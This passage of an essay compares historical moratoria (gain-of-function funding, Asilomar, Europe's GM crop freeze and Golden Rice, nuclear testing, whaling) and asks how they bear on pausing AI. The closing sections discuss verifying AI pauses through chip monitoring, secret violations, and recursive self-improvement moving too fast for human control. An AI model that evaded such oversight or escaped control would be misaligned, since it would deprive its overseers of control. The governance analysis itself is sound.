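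NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Scientists objected that tuberculosis is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the agency had paused everything "anywhere within the vicinity" of gain-of-function research.

The replacement finally came in July 2026, the day before the Fauci hearing. Under the new policy, the government will no longer fund research that makes a biological agent more dangerous if serious harm to society could follow (United States Government, 2026). A single independent body must review any research that might fit this description. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy covers all pathogens, while earlier ones covered only particular pathogens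 or those likely to cause a pandemic.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government means to discourage research on infectious diseases in general (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology is in effect telling the lost-benefits story in advance by saying the policy will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In October 2026 NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but forbade it to look for new viruses in wildlife (SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions*,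 2026). If another virus jumps from animals to people, critics will probably point to that rule.

The suspended projects can go forward for review once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy allowed 90 days for the body, until 18 October, and 120 days for guidance to research institutions, until 17 November. But another passage gives departments 180 days for their guidance, until mid-January 2027. Only the government can meet these conditions, so a researcher with a harmless tuberculosis project can do nothing to end the suspension. Anyone writing exit conditions for an AI pause could avoid this weakness.

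### Why the memories differ

The most likely reason the two pauses are remembered differently is what happened after them. New medicines followed Asilomar, and no known epidemic came from the research, while the 2014 pause ended two years before a pandemic that killed millions. People mostly imagine better alternatives after something has gone badly, so they had little reason to wish the 1974 moratorium had lasted longer. Any explanation is an inference from two cases that differ in many other ways.

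If an altered bacterium had caused an epidemic in 1980, people might well remember Asilomar as the place where scientists gave themselves permission to carry on. Without COVID-19, few people outside virology would have heard of the 2014 pause. A later harm also has to resemble the danger that prompted a pause to affect how the pause is remembered. In 1977 a strain of influenza reappeared after two decades, and many scientists suspect it came from a vaccine trial or a laboratory. The strain had nothing to do with recombinant DNA, and Asilomar's reputation did not suffer.

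Voluntary restraint is probably not enough to earn a pause admiration. In 2012, as in 1974, scientists began a pause themselves, kept it fairly short and ended it as governments were writing rules, yet hardly anyone holds up the 2012 pause, on bird flu research, as a model. In the 1970s researchers could show that most of the danger was smaller than they had feared, and they could soon point to insulin as a benefit. The risks of making pathogens more dangerous are still hard to calculate, and the benefits, such as better warning of a pandemic, are hard to see even when they are real.

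The scope of each pause and the way it ended may also have affected how it was remembered. The 1974 letter named two kinds of experiment, so everyone knew what had stopped. For the pause that began in 2014, officials used a disputed definition and allowed exceptions, which later let Fauci and Paul argue over whether the same project counted. Journalists watched scientists agree in 1975 on how to end the first pause, whereas the health department ended the funding pause in 2017 with an administrative decision that most people never noticed. When the pandemic came, few people outside the field could have said why the research had resumed or who was checking it.

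The exclusion of the public explains less, because scientists and officials made the main decisions in both cases. Asilomar's reputation may have escaped visible damage from this only because nothing went wrong. Party politics probably made the later dispute more bitter, but it cannot explain all of the concern, since Lipsitch and other scientists were calling for tighter controls on this research years before the pandemic.

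## Did Europe's halt on genetically modified crops cost lives, as critics say?

Twenty years after biologists agreed at Asilomar to resume work with recombinant DNA, companies were selling seeds they had made with it. American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996. The European Union also approved a few GM crops, but stopped approving new ones in 1998. Critics say Europe lost an industry because of the halt, and people died in poorer countries whose governments followed Europe's lead.

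### A halt without a ban

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the EU needed approval from a large majority of member states or, if they could not agree, from the European Commission, the EU's executive. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it from farm to shop. They had enough votes to do so, and the Commission did not overrule them. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe this as a political decision to withhold approvals until the EU had agreed on stricter rules. No parliament enacted the halt, so it was a de facto freeze, but unusually, five governments had announced it and said what would end it.

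In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which judges trade disputes. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. A WTO panel found that the EU had applied a "general de facto moratorium" from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was set up (WTO, 2006). It ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, and that six countries had banned particular GM crops without adequate risk assessments. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops are safe, so critics can't fairly cite its ruling as proof that Europe's fears were groundless.

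By then the freeze was over. The new labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn. But member states remained deadlocked over cultivation, and many supermarkets had promised customers not to sell GM food. European farmers now feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soy every year, but they grow very little GM food. Since 2004 the EU has approved one new GM crop for planting, a starch potato that its German maker, BASF, withdrew within two years. Farmers, nearly all in Spain and Portugal, still grow one insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban GM cultivation without showing a risk, and most have.

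### The charge over Golden Rice

The best-known claim about lost lives concerns Golden Rice, a crop that nobody meant to grow in Europe. Ordinary rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 scientists in Switzerland and Germany added genes that make the plant produce it in the grain too, which turns the grain yellow. They planned to give the rice to poor farmers in countries where many children go blind or die from lack of vitamin A.

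Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what India had lost by not having Golden Rice. They assumed that farmers could have planted it from 2002 and that it would have saved about 204,000 disability-adjusted life years annually, the figure from an earlier study's pessimistic scenario. Disability-adjusted life years measure healthy life lost to death or illness, including blindness. On these assumptions, India lost 2.04 million of them over ten years, or 1.42 million after discounting.

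They then asked why a government would forgo such a benefit. It must fear some further cost, they reasoned, such as losing votes, and might wait to learn whether the fear was justified. They calculated how large the feared cost would have to be to make waiting seem worthwhile:

G = N × (μ + (1 − q)h) ÷ (μ + h)

N is the net benefit of the rice, $2.76 billion, and μ is the discount rate, 0.02955. Wesseler and Zilberman set h at 0.1, so the government expects to wait ten years for an answer, and q, the chance that the fear proves groundless, at 0.5. This gives $1.70 billion, or about $199 million a year for ten years, which they treat as a measure of the opponents' power. But they inferred this cost from the delay rather than observing it. If the rice was not ready, farmers would not have been growing it even if the government had no fear of voters.

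The estimate also implies fewer deaths than "1.4 million life years" may suggest. Wesseler and Zilberman put India's total loss from vitamin A deficiency at 2.3 million life years and 71,600 child deaths a year. The rice would have prevented about 9% of the lost life years, and the same share of deaths is about 6,000 a year. Even this may be too high. Earlier trials had suggested that vitamin A capsules reduced deaths by nearly a quarter, but in a trial with about a million Indian children, published in 2013, the reduction was about 4%, which could have been chance. Some nutritionists doubt that enough children in the 2013 trial took the capsules.

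Writers who repeated the estimate left out most of these assumptions. *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, in Scientific American, said that, apart from regulatory approval, the rice had been ready to start saving millions of lives. *Ban on gmos has a high price* (2015), in Resource, the magazine of Wesseler's university, blamed India for refusing to import the rice, though no country had any to export.

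In June 2016, 107 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to stop campaigning against GM crops, and Golden Rice in particular. They asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking the rice and that it had failed as a solution. Most of the laureates had won their prizes for work unrelated to rice breeding. Their signatures are good evidence that scientists consider GM food safe, but not of why Golden Rice was late.

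### Was the rice ready?

Stone and Glover, who study farming in Asia, had already argued that it was not. Their paper *Disembedding grain* (2016) traces the breeding work. The seeds that reached the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines in January 2001 were of a type that Filipino farmers don't usually grow, so breeders had to cross the new trait into local varieties over many generations. By 2008 IRRI was testing nine versions, which differed in where the added genes had landed in the plant's DNA. From 2011 to 2013 it ran field trials of the most promising version, but it yielded less than ordinary rice that was otherwise identical. Stone and Glover concluded that the new strains "simply are not ready".

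Indian breeders had a similar problem. In 2017 Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues reported that crossing the version from those trials into a popular Indian rice produced stunted, pale plants that yielded poorly, because the added DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes. The original rice of 2000 contained only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Later versions contained up to 35, so a child would have needed some 20 times as much of the original for the same benefit. The richer versions date from 2005, three years after Wesseler and Zilberman's starting date.

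Stone does not oppose Golden Rice, and said in WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* that it had deserved a chance to succeed. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Activists played ‘no role’ in delaying Golden Rice’?* (2016), from a website that supports GM crops, accuses him of joining critics who seem to relish every setback. That complaint is about his motives, which do not affect the yield results.

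Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, gave a better reply. They defended 2002 as the date experienced breeders had expected, and argued that regulation itself had slowed the breeding. Each version needs its own expensive approval, so developers have to pick one early and breed from it. Without that expense, they could have bred many versions into many local varieties at once and kept the best.

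### Approved, planted and stopped

The Philippines is the only country that has approved Golden Rice for commercial planting. The dates come mainly from Stone and Glover, the Philippine Court of Appeals' 2024 decision, and statements by PhilRice, the government institute that developed the rice with IRRI.

| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 to February 2017 | Breeders adapted and tested the rice | 16 years |
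| February 2017 to July 2021 | Regulators considered it while campaigners objected | 4 years 5 months |
| July 2021 to April 2024 | Farmers could legally grow it | 2 years 9 months |
| From April 2024 | A court stopped commercial planting | At least 20 months |

Regulators took nearly 27 months just to permit a field trial. They spent part of that time on public consultation, including two meetings that the National Anti-Poverty Commission held with farmers' and other groups. Critics still complained that nobody had heard their objections properly.

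In October 2022 Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others asked the Supreme Court to stop the rice, using a legal remedy that protects Filipinos' constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court passed the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the permit on 17 April 2024 because of a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the environmental effects. It amended the ruling that August but kept the halt. PhilRice appealed. In December 2025 the halt was still in force and under Supreme Court review, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

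The ruling did not stop regulators from approving other GM rice. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that they cleared a variety with extra iron and zinc in April 2026. ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, had worked with a pesticide and seed industry group to organise a two-day event about biotechnology for Philippine judges. MASIPAG wants this rice stopped too. It argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which a new seed won't cure, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026).

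Even without the court case, Golden Rice might have done less good in the Philippines than its supporters hoped. Stone and Glover report that vitamin A deficiency among Filipino children fell from 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008, when the country was using supplements and fortified food. They add that researchers had tested the rice only on well-nourished people, though malnourished children often eat little fat, which the body needs to absorb beta-carotene. Stone and Glover later studied more than 115 rice farmers and found no clear way for the rice to reach poor children even if regulators approved it, according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*.

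### Dividing a delay among its causes

If regulation slowed the breeding, as Wesseler and Zilberman say, regulators are responsible for some of the 16 years that the table lists for developing the plant. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the delay to blame on regulators and campaigners.

An invented example shows why years of delay can't always be divided between their causes. Suppose breeders have three versions of a crop, each takes four years to test, and only the third works. If regulation makes it too expensive to test more than one at a time, they need twelve years. Without the regulation, they could test all three together and finish in four. They would also finish in four if the first version had worked. The eight-year delay needed both causes, so a critic can truthfully blame regulation for all of it, and a regulator can truthfully blame the faulty plants for the same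 eight years. There is no single answer to how much of the delay was due to regulation, but we can say that the crop would have arrived eight years sooner without it.

The evidence on Golden Rice allows only a rough answer to that second question. IRRI was testing nine versions at once by 2008, so regulation did not always limit breeders to one at a time. It may still have discouraged them from trying more versions or replacing a poor one sooner. The breeding would have taken years under any rules, and breeders did not yet have a version that yielded well at any point in the decade Wesseler and Zilberman count, 2002 to 2012. Their estimate therefore holds only if regulation caused nearly all of the breeding delay, which they have not shown.

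The evidence against regulators is stronger after 2017, when breeders had a usable version. Bangladesh's rice institute applied for approval that November and was still waiting years later, although the country had approved a GM eggplant in 2013.

Campaigning is harder to separate from regulation, because campaigners mostly work by persuading regulators and courts. Protesters uprooted a Philippine test field in 2013, but researchers had plots elsewhere. Campaigners are most clearly responsible for the halt since 2024, because the court acted on their petition. Greenpeace could plausibly deny blocking the crop in 2016, when it was not ready, but could hardly deny it after asking a court to block the crop.

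### Europe's part in it

Even if regulators and campaigners caused a delay, Europe was not necessarily responsible for it. Critics say that Europe influenced poorer countries through trade and example. According to UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, the United States argued in the WTO case that the European halt had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict GM products and research. There is some evidence for this. In 2002, during a food shortage, Zambia refused American food aid containing GM maize, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe. Aid agencies brought in other grain, and no one has reliably counted any deaths from the refusal.

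India approved GM cotton and the Philippines approved GM maize in 2002, during Europe's halt. Filipino farmers now grow GM maize on 741,000 hectares. The halt did not stop those crops, so it probably wasn't the main obstacle to Golden Rice, which nobody submitted for planting in the Philippines until 13 years after the halt ended. European attitudes, and campaign groups based in Europe, probably made Asian governments more cautious. That caution may have led to deaths, but no one has produced a credible count.

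### Did Europe lose an industry?

Europe's loss of research is easier to document. The Commission's research centre reported in 2003 that applications for GM field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998. In its survey, 61% of private companies said they had cancelled GM projects, mainly because of unclear rules and an uncertain market. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina, cutting about 140 jobs in Europe and citing a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. Approvals had resumed eight years earlier, so BASF was reacting to continuing resistance to GM crops rather than to the original freeze.

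The claim that Europe's rivals gained from the halt is therefore partly true. Europe lost more in laboratories and jobs than in ownership. European firms stayed in the business, and Germany's Bayer bought Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, in 2018.

Europe's farmers seem to have lost less. Maize yields in western Europe have risen about as fast as in the United States, and in 2016 the American National Academies found no sign that GM crops had sped up the growth of American yields. Climate, subsidies and farm sizes differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive. A comparison within Spain is more useful. In a survey of farmers from 2002 to 2004, GM maize yielded about 12% more in Zaragoza, where the insect it resists is common, and made no clear difference in two other provinces. ISAAA reports an average gain of 30% in four Philippine provinces. Most GM crops are designed to resist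 insects or tolerate weedkillers, so they help most where farmers lack other ways to control pests and weeds. Many European farmers already have other ways. Europe may have lost more from crops that its scientists never developed, but nobody can measure that.

### The law on gene editing

Europeans argued about much of this again when the EU revised its rules for new genomic techniques. These techniques, such as CRISPR, let breeders change a plant's own genes precisely, often without adding DNA from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the rules for GM crops applied to such plants, and in 2023 the Commission proposed looser rules for them.

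The Council, which represents member states, adopted the new law in spring 2026 after years of dispute over patents and sustainability, according to the European Commission's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026). Parliament approved it without changes on 17 June. The law will apply from 2028, two years after it enters into force, according to Fruitnet's *European Parliament vote will see gene-editing technologies regulated in same manner*. Until then, gene-edited crops remain under the GM rules.

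Under the law, plants that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most of the GM rules, while plants with larger changes will stay under them. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* explains that countries may still ban growing the plants with larger changes, and that organic farmers cannot use either kind.

Supporters of the EU's regulation on new genomic techniques argued that Europe must not fall behind a second time. The German seed company KWS called the law important for the EU's ability "to remain competitive in plant breeding", according to AgriBusiness Global's *Seed Industry Applauds EU Approval of New Genomic Techniques Regulation*. In January 2024 more than 30 Nobel laureates signed a letter supporting the proposal. WePlanet, which also campaigns against Germany's nuclear exit, organised the letter.

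Opponents called the plants "new GMOs" to remind Europeans of crops they had already rejected. They demanded labelling and traceability for the food, as the five governments had in 1999. The new law requires a label on seed in the first category but not on the food made from it, so opponents can say the law gives up what the freeze achieved for those plants.

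## How long do pauses last, and how far do these precedents apply to AI?

Europe's freeze on GM crop approvals lasted about five years. The biologists' first pause lasted seven months, and California's ban on new reactors has lasted fifty years so far. Researchers have to compare many cases to find out how long pauses normally last and whether the same would be true for AI.

### Twelve moratoria

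The twelve moratoria that Herzog and Parson compared include the pauses on recombinant DNA, dangerous viruses and European GM crops. The table shows the other nine, up to early 2016:

| What stopped | When it was supposed to end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New territorial claims in Antarctica | With the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 | Still in force |
| Mining in Antarctica | With a mining treaty, which countries agreed to negotiate in 1976 | Australia and France refused to ratify the treaty, and in 1991 countries adopted a fifty-year moratorium instead |
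| Nuclear weapons tests | With a test ban treaty | The first pause collapsed in 1961; separate national pauses have mostly held since the 1990s |
| Oil drilling along part of the US–Mexico sea border | After ten years, from 2000 | Extended to 2014, when an agreement on shared deposits replaced it |
| Dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea | After an expert report in 1985 | Extended indefinitely, then turned into a ban in 1993 |
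| Commercial whaling | After a review by 1990 | Still in force |
| Some trade complaints about intellectual property | After five years, from 1995 | Extended repeatedly |
| US-funded research on living embryos and fetuses | After four months, from 1974 | Lifted in 1975, but effectively blocked again from 1980 |
| Human cloning | After five years, from 1997 | Congress passed no law, but several states and other countries did |

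Embryo research shows how a pause can continue after its formal end. The 1975 rules required an ethics board to review each proposal, but the board's charter and funding expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so researchers had no way to get approval. Congress replaced this accidental halt with a legal one in 1985, lifted it in 1993 and restored much of it a few years later.

Scientific findings helped to end the recombinant DNA restrictions because most opponents objected to the risk. Findings mattered much less when opponents thought the activity was wrong in itself, as with dumping radioactive waste at sea. Experts studied the dumping for six years and found no evidence of significant harm, but they added general remarks about protecting the sea, so both sides could quote them. Political pressure decided the matter. Britain had planned to continue dumping, but stopped when its seafarers'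 union refused to handle the waste.

### The nuclear test pause

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons, and people in many countries demanded an end to the fallout. The Soviet Union proposed a permanent ban on atmospheric tests in 1957, and the United States offered to stop testing for a year. Akalovsky, an American diplomat interviewed for the oral history collection ADST (2016), thought the Soviet leaders did not really want a ban and proposed it knowing the Americans would refuse.

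On 31 March 1958, days after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a system for detecting tests was feasible. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year once treaty talks began. Both sides tested hurriedly until the talks opened on 31 October.

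The nuclear testing pause held for nearly three years, across two presidencies, without inspectors to check it, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). Negotiators could not agree on how to verify a treaty, and France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in 1960. By July 1961, Americans favoured testing by two to one, according to a Gallup poll cited in the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, then carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first of these tests, and atmospheric testing the following April.

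Time magazine blamed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for ending the pause, saying he had decided that fear would serve him better than love. In March 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret, and that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He added that a free society could not keep its best scientists waiting for tests that might never happen. This is the rivals-gained story, and the speed of the Soviet series supports it, because 31 tests take time to prepare. But some Americans had also been pressing to resume testing, partly to develop small battlefield weapons. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, attribute the end of the pause to pressure on both sides.

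People also disagree about what the pause achieved. In 1963 the three governments agreed to ban all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect. Herzog and Parson think the pause helped bring about this treaty by showing that countries could stop testing. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a short history on the website Atomic Archive, credits public alarm at the fallout after testing resumed. Both the pause and the return to testing may have contributed.

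### The whaling moratorium

Fifteen whaling countries founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to manage their industry. For decades it set catch limits higher than its scientists advised, and whale numbers kept falling. Countries that opposed whaling then joined, and in 1982 they won a 25 to 7 vote to set every commercial catch limit at zero from 1986 and to reassess the decision by 1990.

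The commission needs a three-quarters majority to change a limit. With 32 countries voting, that meant 24, so the moratorium proposal would have failed if two supporters had changed sides. The same rule now makes the moratorium hard to end, because nine votes out of 32 are enough to keep it in place. In 1990 the commission's scientists reported that whalers could safely hunt some populations. Members decided to wait for procedures that would make whalers keep to their limits, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. The commission has never put such procedures into effect.

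Gaps in the whaling moratorium may have helped it last. A country could exempt itself by objecting within ninety days, or it could catch whales for research. Japan did both at different times, and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection. Without these exceptions, both might have left the International Whaling Commission early. Japan did leave in 2019, and now hunts whales commercially in its own waters.

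Conservationists credit the moratorium with saving the great whales. Whalers killed far fewer after 1986, but demand for whale products was already falling, and the commission had banned hunting blue and humpback whales in the 1960s. The moratorium did more for species that whalers were still hunting in the 1980s, such as minke whales, which were much more numerous.

### Restraint that people miss

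Herzog and Parson studied only halts that someone had adopted. Maas (2022), in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken*, looked more widely for technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. By his count, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

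Maas warns that such cases are easy to miss because unbuilt weapons are much less well known than existing ones. When a government gives up a promising technology because of its danger, people later assume that it would never have worked. Sometimes they are right, and Maas admits that motives are hard to disentangle. He thinks worries about risk, treaties or public opinion were decisive in only a few cases. His list is therefore good evidence that useful technologies are not inevitable, but weaker evidence that governments can stop one because they fear it.

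The pauses people remember are also not a representative sample. Herzog and Parson considered only moratoria that had caused significant debate and that other scholars had written about. Suppose 10 out of 100 pauses go badly, and scholars study nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. Half of the pauses they study will have gone badly, although the true share is one in ten. The record can also be biased in the other direction, because books about moratoria leave out the many proposals that nobody adopted.

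### What the cases have in common

The next table covers the main cases discussed so far. The last column is a judgement, because Y2K is the only case on which a pollster has asked the public directly.

| Case | Who decided | Planned length | Exit condition | Actual length | Dominant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K repair | Owners of computer systems | Until 2000 | None needed | Several years | Overreaction |
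| DDT on American crops, 1972 | Head of the Environmental Protection Agency | Permanent | None | 54 years so far | Lost benefits |
| American reactor orders, after 1978 | Nobody; companies stopped ordering | None | None | About 30 years | Lost benefits |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Government, then parliament | Three months, then permanent | None | 15 years so far | Lost benefits |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists | Until a meeting in early 1975 | Better knowledge or control of the risks | 7 months | Praised as a model |
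| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | Scientists | 60 days | None firm | 1 year | Little remembered |
| Virus research funding, 2014 | US government | About a year | New federal policy | 3 years 2 months | Lifted too soon |
| Virus research funding, 2025 | US government | 120 days | New federal policy | 14 months, and longer for suspended projects | Lost benefits, told in advance |
| European GM crop approvals, 1999 | Five governments | Not stated | Labelling and tracing rules | About 5 years | Lost benefits |
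| Nuclear tests, 1958 | American, Soviet and British governments | One year at first | Test ban treaty | Nearly 3 years | Rivals gained |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | International Whaling Commission | Review by 1990 | New catch limits | 40 years so far | Prevention success |

Seven of these pauses began with a date for ending or reviewing them. Six ran past it, and the recombinant DNA pause ended roughly on schedule. Even the nuclear test pause, which people remember as a failure, lasted almost three times as long as Eisenhower first offered. If each pause were as likely to overrun as not, at least six of seven would overrun about 6% of the time. But that calculation treats the cases as independent, and three concern the same kind of virus research. This sample may also overrepresent overruns, because pauses that end on time give people less to write about.

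Critics blame most of the halts that lasted for years for lost benefits. The main exception is the halt to whaling, and few people outside the whaling countries miss whaling. Length may not be the reason for the criticism, since people who lose something valuable would complain about a short halt too. The eleven cases differ in almost every respect, so nobody can separate the effect of a halt's length from the effect of the value of what was lost.

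### Where AI differs

The precedents are useful for AI only if the conditions that made those pauses last or fail also apply to AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no complete match. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of which acknowledge large differences between the two technologies.

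*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability has been falling to a third each year. If a pause limited only computing while researchers kept improving their methods at that rate, developers would need about half as much computing for the same result after seven months, the length of the recombinant DNA pause. They would need 1/27 as much after three years and 1/243 after five. A limit that was safe at the start would soon be too loose, so the proposal would restrict some research as well. A pause on whaling doesn't weaken in this way, because research alone doesn't make whales easier to catch.

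Speed also affects how rivals respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an American–Chinese pause can hold only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. In 1961 the United States took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric tests. It could wait that long because it already had thousands of nuclear weapons, but an eight-month delay might matter much more in AI.

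**Number of actors.** Three governments could stop nearly all nuclear testing in 1958. Advanced AI development is also concentrated, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a short pause in the United States alone would cover most of the leading work. But private companies do that work, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the beginning.

Agreement on the risks matters as well as the number of people involved. Vermeer attributes the success of the 1974 pause to a small community that shared a view of the risks. When biologists later called for a halt to editing the genes of human embryos, more people had a stake and the ethical questions were harder. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies anyway. Vermeer concludes that an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, and notes that many who signed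 a call for one in 2023 ignored it themselves. Two years after he wrote, the heads of several leading AI companies said that development needs to slow, so agreement may now be closer.

**Military value.** Rivals have more reason to break a pause on something that could help them win a war. Even so, the nuclear test pause held between enemies for almost three years. Most nuclear powers have not tested since the 1990s, partly because they can now check their weapons by other means. AI may be harder to restrain because armies and hospitals can use the same system. Genetic engineering looks like an easier case in Vermeer's comparison partly because he leaves out biological weapons, which the Soviet Union developed in a secret programme that Asilomar did not stop.

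**Visibility of violations.** Other countries can detect the radioactive material from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Dumping waste at sea is easier to hide. Soviet ships did it routinely during the 1980s moratorium while officials denied it, which became public only in 1993. AI training could be similarly hard to detect. Many researchers therefore want to monitor the chips, which few companies can make, and *The Closing Window* (2026) considers an agreement that would put large groups of chips in monitored data centres. One work in Hatz's review argues that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear arms control, if governments prepare the methods in time. Others point out that chips emit no radiation and that nobody can recall a trained model after its release.

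These pauses may have lasted because countries gave up little: they only stopped making new claims in Antarctica, and few still depended on whaling when the pause began in 1986. By contrast, AI is already useful in many industries, and each improvement can earn money. Maas notes that governments found it easier to give up technologies that would have taken a long time to build and earned nothing in the meantime.

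Vermeer describes an expensive restriction on encryption. Until about 2000, the United States limited exports of strong encryption software. American companies probably lost customers to foreign competitors, while determined users obtained strong encryption anyway. Some products also included a deliberately weak version for export, which was still causing security flaws in 2023.

### The case that the precedents mislead

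The historical findings above may not apply to AI, because none of the paused technologies could do research. AI systems can increasingly help to develop their successors, which makes a secret violation of a pause more dangerous, but they might also help researchers make AI safe. A pause could therefore delay the safety work needed to end it. Developers could still use existing systems for that work, so the length of the delay depends on how much better the systems prevented by the pause would have been at it.

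The proposed conditions for ending an AI pause may also be harder to meet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes lifting a halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause catastrophe. Biologists could test whether a laboratory bacterium survived outside the laboratory, but nobody has an equally simple test for an AI system more capable than any yet built. If people disagree about what counts as justified confidence, scientists' reports could change few votes, as happened during the pause on whaling.

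History also contains no example of the worst outcome that people fear from AI, which is human extinction. Every case in the table left survivors who could argue about it, but if a government lifted an AI pause too soon and everyone died, nobody would be left to blame the decision. Past pauses therefore cannot show how often dangers of that kind turn out to be real, and a run of false alarms about smaller dangers is weak evidence about them.

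Hatz replies to such objections that an analogy can be useful even where it fails. Someone who learns why nuclear inspections would not work for software knows what an AI agreement needs instead. This defence works better for lessons about blame than for lessons about how long pauses last. How long a pause lasts depends heavily on the technology, so the lengths in the table are a poor forecast for AI. How people assign blame afterwards depends more on voters, companies and officials, who would be much the same after an AI pause.

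## What stories are already told about slowing AI?

Voters, companies and officials are already assigning blame for an AI pause that has barely started. In September 2026 the leaders of four AI companies endorsed slower development, and six days later some of their customers sued. People have also had more than three years to judge an earlier proposed pause that never happened.

### The six-month pause of 2023

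On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI the same year, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

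Amodei now writes that slowing AI "made little sense back then", because researchers could have done little with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive or hack. He says studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

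Amodei's argument applies to research on the models themselves. The signatories also wanted rules and audits, which people could have started to design while the models were weak. Amodei also has a stake in the question, since Anthropic had launched its first chatbot eight days before the letter appeared. But the pause might not have stopped much. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was not yet training GPT-4's successor.

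### What Amodei proposed in 2026

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and to have outside evaluators confirm it. He does not mean that they halt training or technical progress.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would partly require legal help from governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

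Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for people to understand and control the results. The second reason was an incident in July.

### A disaster that nearly happened?

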